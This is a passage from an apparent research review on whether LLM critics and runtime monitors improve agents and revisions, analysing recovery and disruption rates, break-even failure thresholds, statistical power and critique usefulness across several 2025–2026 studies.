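| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
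| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | +0.3 |

MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The smaller changes are less certain because each GAIA figure comes from 30 tasks run three times. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that with this sample they could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

### Where the harm came from

The critic interrupted many runs that would have succeeded. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen solved 58 without the critic, and the critic intervened at least three times on 78. It must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen could solve alone, a false-alarm rate of at least 62%.

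A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. A critic that checks every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to each step in a successful run, it would interrupt about 65% of successful ten-step runs at least once.

Rescaling the probabilities shows how much the cut-off matters. It leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but it reduced interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM and only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax.

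Changing the cut-off did not solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen on HotPotQA. The best, 0.7, gave a success rate of 54%, below the 57% without the critic. The results rose and fell irregularly as the cut-off increased (51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48%), which looks more like noise than a real effect. A cut-off of 0.6 gave 51% in this test but 54.7% in the main experiment, with the same type of intervention.

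They also compared the critic with simpler rules for when to intervene:

| When the system intervenes (Qwen, HotPotQA) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At the critic's rate, but without the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeds 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeds 0.7 | 54.0% |

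Intervening with the critic was only 2 points better than intervening at the same rate without it. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all rather than from choosing the wrong moments. This is plausible, but using the main experiment's 54.7% would put the critic almost 6 points ahead, so its predictions may have been more useful than this comparison suggests.

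An interruption can spoil a correct answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and refers to Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", but after three interventions it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. In another case, it immediately identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent began to search, and the search triggered further interventions until the agent ran out of steps without answering. Runs without an answer became common with MiniMax, rising from 3.3% to 46.1% of its HotPotQA runs.

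Some interventions did help. Qwen first guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals, but corrected this after the interventions led it to do more research.

Vasudev and colleagues trace all the losses on HotPotQA to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer, and recommend leaving those steps alone. Two of their results don't fit this explanation well. Waiting until after step 5 should have removed the harm, but Qwen still scored 4 points below its usual rate. On ALFWorld, late interventions removed the benefit. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, the same as its rate without the critic.

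More detailed feedback did not reliably fix the problem either. In one test, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation to replace the standard warning. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without the critic. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### The failure rate at which intervention pays

Vasudev and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether to use such a critic. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without it. Let r be the share of those failures that succeed with the critic (recoveries), and d the share of successes that fail with it (disruptions). These are the repair and damage rates applied to whole runs. As with revised answers, the expected change in the success rate is pr − (1 − p)d, so the critic helps only if

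p > d/(r + d).

This is the break-even share from the earlier worked example, used here to decide whether to switch the critic on at all.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the recovery rate r was 12% and the disruption rate d was 56%, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The gain was positive because the agent failed about eight times as often as it succeeded, which outweighed disruption being almost five times as likely as recovery.

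Gains were smaller in the full experiment. Rescaled rollbacks, the type that Vasudev and colleagues recommend for pilots, added 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM. Warnings based on the raw probabilities produced the largest gain, 2.8 points, or 17 extra successes in 606 runs. The study reports a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for this gain, without correcting for testing several variants. Correcting for four variants would raise it to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

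If p, r and d come from the same runs, the rule is true by definition, because it restates the difference between recoveries and disruptions. It becomes a prediction when someone applies the rates from a pilot to other tasks. The paper's pooled rates for HotPotQA and GAIA predict poorly. For Qwen, r is 17% and d is 22%, which gives a threshold of 56%. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, so the rule predicts a gain of almost 10 points, but every variant lowered Qwen's success rate.

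The counts behind those rates are also odd. Qwen has 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would be a clear net gain, but it lost accuracy on both benchmarks. The counts probably refer to interventions, not tasks, because the paper elsewhere gives the same recovery percentages as rates per intervention. One run can include several interventions, so these rates don't belong in a rule where p is a share of tasks.

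### Recoveries and disruptions from chance alone

An agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without any help. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model produce the same output each time, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

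Results vary much more on individual tasks than in the total score. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all five runs, so more than half of its successes in an average run were on tasks it failed in at least one of the other four. In *AgentLens* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, the same agent attempted 32 test cases five times each and, on 16 of them, passed some attempts and failed others.

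This affects r and d but not the net change. Suppose an intervention only makes the agent run again. Some failures will turn into successes by luck, and on average an equal number of successes will turn into failures. The two cancel out in the net change, but a researcher who compares single runs would count them as recoveries and disruptions.

Vasudev and colleagues' test of a "best-of-two" strategy gives an idea of how many recoveries and disruptions would happen by chance. The strategy runs the agent twice and keeps the better result, so its gain over a single run equals the share of tasks that only the second run solves. The table below compares these chance recoveries and disruptions with those from rescaled rollbacks on HotPotQA, as shares of all tasks. The rollback recoveries are the paper's calculated gains for a perfect predictor, which would intervene only in failing runs. The rollback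 disruptions are calculated from those recoveries and the net changes.

| | Qwen | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries with rollback | 7.7% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Recoveries with a plain retry | 11.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Disruptions with rollback | 10.0% | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| Disruptions with a plain retry | 11.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% |

Chance could account for every recovery and disruption with Qwen and GLM. But with MiniMax, rollbacks disrupted almost three times as many runs as a retry would, and recovered far fewer.

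The size of the chance effect is uncertain because the paper gives several figures for the gain from best-of-two: 6.7 to 11.0 points (used for the table above), 11 to 17 in the main text, and 5.3 and 5.6 in a smaller analysis of Qwen and GLM. Even with the lowest figures, plain retries would account for more than half of Qwen's recoveries and disruptions and most or all of GLM's.

Chance also pulls the estimated threshold towards the agent's current failure rate. For Qwen, a plain retry recovers 11.0 of the 43.0 points of failures, or 26%, and disrupts 11.0 of the 57.0 points of successes, or 19%. The threshold is then 0.19/(0.26 + 0.19), or 43%, which is Qwen's failure rate. An intervention that does nothing always has a threshold equal to the agent's current failure rate. Someone who used this 43% threshold for an agent that fails 60% of the time would expect a benefit from an intervention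 that has no effect.

Vasudev and colleagues argue that a retry does not count as a recovery. They tested single-shot code generation, where the agent writes one patch without tools, and expected r to be close to zero because the attempts are independent and the critic adds no information. But they define a recovery as a task that fails without the critic and succeeds with it, and a lucky second attempt fits that definition. A control group of plain retries would show how many recoveries and disruptions come from retrying alone.

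The interventions also achieved little even with perfect predictions. Restarting every run that was going to fail would gain Qwen 11.0 points, compared with 7.7 from rollbacks, although restarting uses more computation because the agent gets a full allowance of steps again. When d is greater than r, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the agent twice and choosing the better result. That requires a good ranker, as in JETTS, and their own critic was too inconsistent in a small test to serve as one.

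### What a 50-task pilot can detect

An agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks. That is too few to estimate d, because each additional disruption changes the estimate by almost 20 points.

The published percentages fit three runs of each of the 50 tasks, with 16 successes, 9 of them disrupted, and 134 failures, 16 of them recovered. They can't come from one run of each task, because five successes would mean a failure rate of 90% and six would mean 88%. Even with three runs per task, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 33% to 77%. The true interval is probably wider, because runs of the same task are not independent.

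The exact version of McNemar's test, a paired test, avoids estimating r and d separately. The researcher runs every task with and without the critic and ignores the tasks where the outcome is the same. The remaining tasks, called discordant, are recoveries or disruptions. If the critic has no effect, each discordant task is equally likely to be either, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The test therefore accounts for chance recoveries and disruptions without a separate estimate of how common they are.

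The 100 HotPotQA tasks described above had 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries. Eighteen coin tosses produce a split at least this uneven 48% of the time, so the net loss of four tasks is no evidence of harm. The reconstructed ALFWorld pilot, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions, has a p-value of 0.23. Under the rule, this result meant the critic should be used, but a critic with no effect could easily have produced it.

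A single run of 50 tasks would have about eight discordant tasks at these rates, and all eight would have to differ in the same direction to give a p-value below 0.05. The pilot would need roughly 650 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.5 points.

Large losses are much easier to detect. At MiniMax's rates on HotPotQA, a 50-task pilot would have about 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries, with a p-value of about 0.002. Vasudev and colleagues say their pilot is mainly useful for identifying when not to intervene, and it would work well for damage on this scale.

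Small gains take many runs to detect, even on large benchmarks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which draws on the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, a 2-point gain on their 500 coding tasks takes about 9 runs to detect, and a 1-point gain takes about 36.

### Critics that helped agents

Vasudev and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other critics. All the interventions used the 0.6-billion-parameter critic, both types of intervention were deliberately simple, and all the agents ran in the same software framework. They also did not test whether a pilot on one kind of task predicts results on another. Several studies later in 2026 found that critics could improve agents during a run, usually when the critics gave more specific advice or were trained on what their advice achieved.

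In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to advise coding agents every few steps. The critic points out errors, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a general direction without writing code. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the best critic raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points. Every gain was significant in an exact McNemar test. Runs with and without a critic shared their first steps, which reduces chance differences.

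Qwen3-32B gained the least, with its success rate rising from 8.8% to 14.4%. The published p-value and confidence interval fit 40 recoveries and 12 disruptions, which would mean the critic disrupted about 27% of the agent's successes and recovered 9% of its failures. It helped overall because the agent failed 91% of the time. At these rates, a critic would help only if the agent failed more than about 76% of the time. All six agents failed at least 78% of tasks without a critic, so these results don't show that such a critic would be safe with an agent that usually succeeds.

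Part of the benefit may come from reminders to finish. After step 100 of 150, the critic has instructions to favour submitting the work. GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent that gained most, submitted a solution in 36% of runs without a critic and 83% with one. An untrained critic with the same instructions raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 29.8%. Trained critics raised it to 35.8% and 37.6%, so training helped beyond the reminders. A fixed reminder without a critic would have been a useful control.

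In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic only when the agent went on to complete the task. After training, the agent could choose when to ask for advice, up to three times per run. Over eight runs of each task, the critic raised a small Qwen agent's success rate from 23.8% to 49.7% on ALFWorld, and from 21.6% to 46.9% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. The same critic model without this training lowered the ALFWorld rate to 20.2%, so access to a critic does not by itself explain the gain.

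The MuSiQue critic also helped agents it had not trained with. It raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a much larger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%. But a stronger model was not necessarily a better critic. When Kimi K3 advised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent on airline customer-service tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 74.4% to 62.5%. With Polezhaev's two trained critics, it rose to 75.6% and 78.1%, but these small gains are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks.

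Two other studies suggest that predicting failure is the wrong goal for deciding when to intervene. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and tried several actions from there. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46%. Giving up was best in another 48%, where the expert couldn't rescue the run or rescuing it wasn't worthwhile. An accurate predictor can give both groups the same risk, so its score doesn't show whether to hand over or give up.

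Zhang's team then trained a controller on the results of the different actions instead of on failure alone. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while a controller based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. These results are better evidence about when to intervene than about critiques, because the stronger model took over the task.

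In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested advice at every step before the last in 1,864 runs, using two agents and three benchmarks. They compared 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty and found that the best predictors of failure were not the best guides to where advice would help. For one agent, the model's own estimate of how likely its last step was to be correct was among the weakest predictors of failure but the most consistent guide to where to give advice.

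They trained a monitor on the measured effects of advice and limited how often it could interrupt successful runs. The monitor raised scores in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. The advice in these tests combined a diagnosis with suggested next steps and a list of the agent's common mistakes. When the feedback came instead from a critic that checked the agent's work, one agent, Gemma, gained between 0.2 and 5.6 points.

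Li and colleagues also included the control that Vasudev's study lacks. They returned the agent to the same step and let it continue without a message, then subtracted the resulting change in success rate from the change with advice. When the monitor could review complete ALFWorld runs before choosing a step, its advice raised Gemma's success rate by 10.7 points, of which 5.0 remained after the subtraction. For the other agent, a Qwen model, 17.3 of 25.9 points remained. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, none of Qwen's 1.1-point gain from advice during the run remained.

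## Open-ended tasks: the same critique given to different solvers

The agents in the last section either completed a task or failed it, but an essay or a piece of music has no such test. It can improve in one respect and get worse in another, and competent judges may disagree about which version is better. Researchers therefore have to replace both kinds of score. The critic rates an answer or chooses between two versions instead of calling an answer right or wrong. To replace the count of repairs and damage, a rater, usually another language model, compares the text before and after revision and calls it improved, unchanged or degraded.

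### Improved, unchanged and degraded

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of rating to answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. One model writes a list of criteria for a particular answer, such as whether the conclusion follows from the steps. For each criterion, a second model produces a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. GPT-5 then scores the original and rewritten answers on the same criterion.

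CriticGen improved 73.17% of the answers, left 20.11% unchanged and degraded 6.72%. The worst of the other models, Mistral-7B, degraded 27.42%. A fairer comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B, which degraded 10.76%, because Du and colleagues trained this version of CriticGen from that model.

The table compares these results with how closely each model's scores matched the reference scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

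| Model | Correlation of scores | Improved | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 56.71% | 27.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 69.49% | 10.76% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.81 | 73.79% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 | – | 4.32% |
| CriticGen (7B) | 0.95 | 73.17% | 6.72% |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored answers about equally well, but Mistral's revisions made two and a half times as many answers worse. CriticGen gave by far the most accurate scores, yet Qwen2.5-32B made fewer answers worse and Ministral improved slightly more. Each model wrote its own revisions, so these results also depend on how well it writes and solves problems, as in RealCritic.

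Du and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter version that rewrote answers without giving a score, reason or suggestion. It improved 62% of the answers, compared with 74% for the full version, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a written critique. Leaving out only the reasons, or only the suggestions, lowered the figure to 60% or 62%, so neither part seems to have helped without the other.

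Like repair and damage shares, these percentages depend on the mix of answers, and this test set was built to cover the whole range of scores. GPT-5 rated each rewrite on only one criterion, so a rewrite that adds a missing step but muddles the rest of the explanation could still count as an improvement.

### Changing the critic or changing the solver

In CriticGen, the critic and the solver are the same model, so its results can't separate the effect of good advice from that of good rewriting. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied the critic and the solver separately on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments. In one set of comparisons, the same solver revised the same draft using a critique from either a smaller or a larger critic. In the other, a smaller and a larger solver revised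 the same draft using the same critique.

The open model gpt-oss-120B rated the critique without seeing the revision, then rated how well the revision followed the critique. WritingBench's own evaluator scored the text before and after revision. All three ratings used a 10-point scale. The table shows the larger model's result minus the smaller one's.

| Change | Model or draft held fixed | Critique rating | Followed | Text improvement |
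|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-4B as solver | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B as solver | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-32B as solver | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B as solver | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B as solver | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Solver, 4B to 32B | Qwen3-4B draft | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
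| Solver, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B draft | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Solver, 3B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B draft | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Solver, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B draft | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

On average, a larger critic added 0.09 points to the improvement and a larger solver added 0.39. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the solver, and that ratings of the critique alone don't predict it.

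The results support critique ratings more than this suggests. The larger critic led to a better text in all five comparisons, and the improvement tended to be bigger where its rating advantage was bigger. Its critiques were rated only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher, so there was little reason to expect a large effect on the text.

The comparison of solvers has a different weakness, which is that no solver was tested without a critique. A 32-billion-parameter model would probably improve a 4-billion-parameter model's draft without any advice. The higher ratings for following the critique suggest that the advice mattered, but a strong model may fix the same problems on its own and still be rated as following the critique.

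A better-rated critique can be less useful to the solver. In one example, a story about martial arts was supposed to centre on calligraphy. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the 8B solver did most of this. The 32B critic wanted a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The solver added a few isolated symbols but never connected the rival to the climax. The 32B critic's advice was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the solver followed it much less (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues selected this case because the ratings diverged, so it doesn't show how often better-rated advice is followed less.

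The choice of solver can reverse the ranking of two critics. Suppose the first critic proposes a redesign that would add 2 points if the solver carried it out, and the second proposes local edits that would add 1 point. A failed attempt changes nothing. A weak solver that succeeds at the redesign a quarter of the time and at the local edits three quarters of the time gains an average of 0.5 points from the first critic and 0.75 from the second. A strong solver that succeeds at both nine times in ten gains an average of 1.8 points from the first and 0.9 from the second.

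### How much the critique adds to a second attempt

Kim and colleagues did include a plain retry in another experiment, where Qwen3-8B revised its own drafts. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench's 100-point scale.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Fixed general advice | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Critique by untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
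| 8B critic trained on ratings of its critiques | +1.90 |
| 8B critic trained on ratings of the revisions | +2.11 |
| 8B critic trained on a joint rating | +2.78 |

A retry alone would have produced about two thirds of the gain seen with gpt-oss-120B's critiques and about a third of the gain seen with the best critic's. Critiques of the wrong text led to worse results than no critique, presumably because the solver tried to follow advice that didn't fit.

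The joint rating is the paper's main proposal. A judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision together, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. This avoids rewarding a critic for an improvement unrelated to its advice. Training on critique scores alone and training on revision scores alone gave results only 0.2 points apart, a difference that random variation between training runs could account for.

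The critic also worked best with the solver it had trained with. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different solver, and used their critiques to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B. Training on the examples from its own critic improved Qwen3-8B's first drafts by 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.3 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. gpt-oss-120B, a large critic with no special training, produced a gain of 3.1 points, more than either critic trained with a different solver.

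Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, give clearer evidence that a critic can help one solver and hinder another. They tested critics on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. GPT-4 compared each revision with the first answer, and the score is the percentage of revisions it preferred, with ties counting half. The table shows the range of scores across five critics in each group, for the weakest and strongest of the five solvers.

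| Critics | Llama-2-7B as solver | Llama-3-70B as solver |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 58.7 | 87.5 |
| Untrained | 60.1–72.1 | 71.4–82.9 |
| Trained on preferences between critiques | 66.4–68.5 | 80.4–84.8 |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 68.0–82.6 | 89.1–93.6 |

All five untrained critics helped the weak solver, but the strong solver, Llama-3-70B, did worse with their critiques than with none. This is probably because Llama-3-70B could already find most of the flaws it was able to fix, and mediocre critiques drew its attention elsewhere. Even its own critiques lowered its score slightly, to 85.5. Training critics on which critiques a judge preferred didn't solve this problem, but training them on whether the judge preferred the revised answer to the original did.

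### Advice that the solver cannot carry out

A correct critique may not lead to a correction. Koo, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Music Post-Production*, studied this problem in a system that mixes separately recorded instruments and vocals into a song. A planning model chooses the audio effects and their initial settings. A critic then listens to the mix and a reference recording, and proposes corrections in one of three forms. It can describe the sound (the vocal is squashed and lifeless), recommend a change to a named tool (raise the threshold of the noise gate, which silences quiet background sound), or give exact numerical settings. The planner converts the first two forms into settings, while the system applies the critic's numerical settings directly.

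The outcome is the distance between the resulting audio and a professional mix of the same song, so lower is better. Before any correction, the distance was 2.17.

| Form of feedback | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Feedback based on fitted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the sound | 2.26 | 2.09 | 1.87 |
| Advice on a named tool | 2.44 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| Numerical settings | 2.18 | 1.75 | 0.90 |

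The untrained critic's corrections made the mix worse on average in all three forms. With numerical settings, 52% of its 113 corrections improved the mix, so the harmful corrections must have had larger effects on average than the helpful ones. This can't happen when answers are either right or wrong, because each repaired or spoiled answer counts equally. With graded outcomes, counting improved and degraded cases can therefore suggest a net benefit even when the average result got worse.

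General-purpose models also revised less successfully when they wrote a critique first. On another measure of distance from the professional mix, GPT-4o-audio's error rose from 3.67 to 3.95 after three rounds of direct revision, but to 4.53 when the model wrote a critique before each revision. Revising after a critique produced a larger error than revising directly for all three models on both collections of songs.

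The last column of the first table is the best evidence on whether the solver can use correct feedback. The advice in that column came from settings that software had fitted to the professional mix. Applying those settings would have reduced the error from 2.17 to 0.90. The planner achieved about a quarter of that reduction when it had only a description based on the settings, and about a third when it had advice on named tools. Nearly half of the revisions based on these descriptions failed to reduce the error.

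The planner is only part of the problem, because an instruction to raise a threshold "significantly" doesn't specify the number it needs. Numerical feedback supplies that number and bypasses the planner, so its advantage comes partly from the critic doing the solver's job. The comparison between untrained and trained critics is also imperfect, because the untrained critic was a different model and the test had only 20 clips.

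In REFINEBENCH, GPT-5 ended with far fewer fully correct answers than Claude Opus 4.1, although both were told exactly which criteria they had failed. Missing detail in the feedback is therefore a less likely explanation here, and the difference must come mainly from the solvers.

When a correction fails, the critic may have missed the real weakness, the critique may have been too vague, or the solver may have been unable to carry it out. An evaluator can investigate by having a stronger solver revise the same draft with and without the critique. If the stronger solver succeeds only with the critique, the critique was adequate and the original solver was unable to use it. If it succeeds both times, the test doesn't show whether the critique was good. If it fails both times, trying a critique written by someone who knows the answer can show whether better advice would have helped.

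How much this matters depends on what the critic is for. A developer with one solver has no use for correct advice that the solver can't follow, but a person supervising the solver might want to know about a serious flaw even if the solver can't fix it. Rewarding a critic only for successful revisions would discourage it from reporting such flaws. Kim and colleagues' joint rating has the same drawback because it also depends on the solver's performance.

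### Preferred critiques and useful critiques

People's preferences between critiques can predict the quality of revisions as poorly as a model's ratings do. Yu and colleagues asked three doctoral students to compare critiques of 200 answers, and then the revisions that Llama-2-7B had made from them. Every comparison included the researchers' best critic, an 8B Llama model trained on preferences between answers. The table shows this critic's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

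| Compared with | Lead for critiques | Lead for revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | +50.5 | +19.5 |
| The same 8B model, untrained | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| The 8B model trained on preferences between critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |

From the critiques alone, the raters would have placed the last of these competitors close to the winner and Llama-3-70B far behind. The revisions show no such difference among the three. According to Yu and colleagues, the critic trained on preferences between critiques wrote fuller analyses but vaguer suggestions, which the solver couldn't easily use. The raters also found revisions easier to judge. Any two raters agreed on 74% to 80% of the revisions but only 59% to 63% of the critiques.

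*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored critiques both by their verdicts and by the corrections they produced. Its critics read two answers, choose the better one and explain the choice. During training, another model compares the explanation with key points like those people raise in their own critiques, and gives a correct choice a higher reward if the explanation covers those points accurately.

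This reward had little effect on the critic's choices but a large effect on its explanations. Without it, a 12-billion-parameter critic's accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, fell from 77.7% to 76.7%, while the share of correct choices with an unreliable explanation rose from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critic's main arguments with a human critique of the same answers, a method similar to the one behind CriticEval's reference-based scores. The human audit of CriticBench's verdicts also found that correct verdicts often came with poor reasons.

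For the revision test, Li and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter critics on mathematics, programming and open-ended questions. Each critic picked two of eight candidate answers and wrote a critique of the pair, and a separate editor then produced one final answer. The editor's instructions allowed only changes that the critique called for, which limited how much the editor could improve the answer independently.

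EnGRICH had the best direct score, which measured agreement with human critiques, among seven methods, and its critiques led to the largest revision gains among the four methods tested that way. This is limited support for ranking critics by their direct scores, because a method that is better all round will come first on almost any measure, as Critique-RL did. The revision gains also include the benefit of picking better candidates, which JETTS showed can be large even when the critiques contribute little.

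### When the rater shares the critic's tastes

Unlike an arithmetic problem, an essay has no correct answer to check against, so the only measure of its quality is the rater's opinion. If the critic and the rater both favor headings, long answers and extra detail, the solver will add them at the critic's request and the rater will report an improvement, even though a reader might not find the essay any better.

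CriticGen is the most exposed to this problem because GPT-5 wrote its training examples, including the suggested edits and the rewritten answers, and also rated the revisions. Some of CriticGen's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B may therefore come from learning to write in a way that GPT-5 rates highly. Du and colleagues kept only examples to which a Claude model and a Gemini model gave the same scores as GPT-5, but this checked only the scores, not the rewritten answers. Human raters assessed only the lists of criteria.

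Kim and colleagues checked their rewards by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, rescore 800 revisions. When both models preferred one of two revisions, they agreed 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two models can share biases, so this agreement only shows that the rewards don't just reflect the quirks of a single rater.

People also compared texts for 50 writing tasks. By majority vote, they preferred the solver trained with the best fixed critic to the original solver on 42 tasks and the original on 3. They also preferred it to the solver trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques, by 35 tasks to 7, although the two solvers' automatic scores differed by only about half a point out of 100. The automatic evaluator doesn't seem to have exaggerated this improvement. But people compared only finished systems, so their votes don't test the ratings of individual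 critiques or the comparison of large and small solvers.

Yu and colleagues tested the danger more directly by changing the judge used in training. In the most extreme case, the critic itself judged which answers were better. GPT-4's preference score for the revisions still rose from 75.8 before training to 82.6, close to the 84.3 reached with a much larger Qwen model as judge. This suggests that the critic had not merely learned to satisfy its own preferences. PairRM was the one clearly worse judge. It predicted preferences barely better than chance, and training with it raised the score only to 77.5.

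Tasks with known answers provide a further check on GPT-4's ratings. With Llama-3-8B as the critic, the accuracy of revised answers on the MATH benchmark was 25% before the critic was trained, 22% after training on preferences between critiques, and 32% after training on preferences between answers. GPT-4's preference scores for mathematics gave the same ranking. This shows that its ratings can track real improvement, though mathematics leaves much less room for taste than an essay does.

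The music study scores a mix by its distance from a professional mix rather than by a model's opinion, but a song can have more than one good mix. When Gemini 3.8 Flash revised its mixes after writing critiques, they moved slightly closer to the professional versions, while an automatic estimate of production quality fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Koo and colleagues therefore also ran a listening test with 11 people, who rated the trained system's mixes above those of three general-purpose models but well below the professional ones. The listeners compared only mixes from complete systems, so the ranking of numerical settings above verbal advice still depends on the automatic measures.
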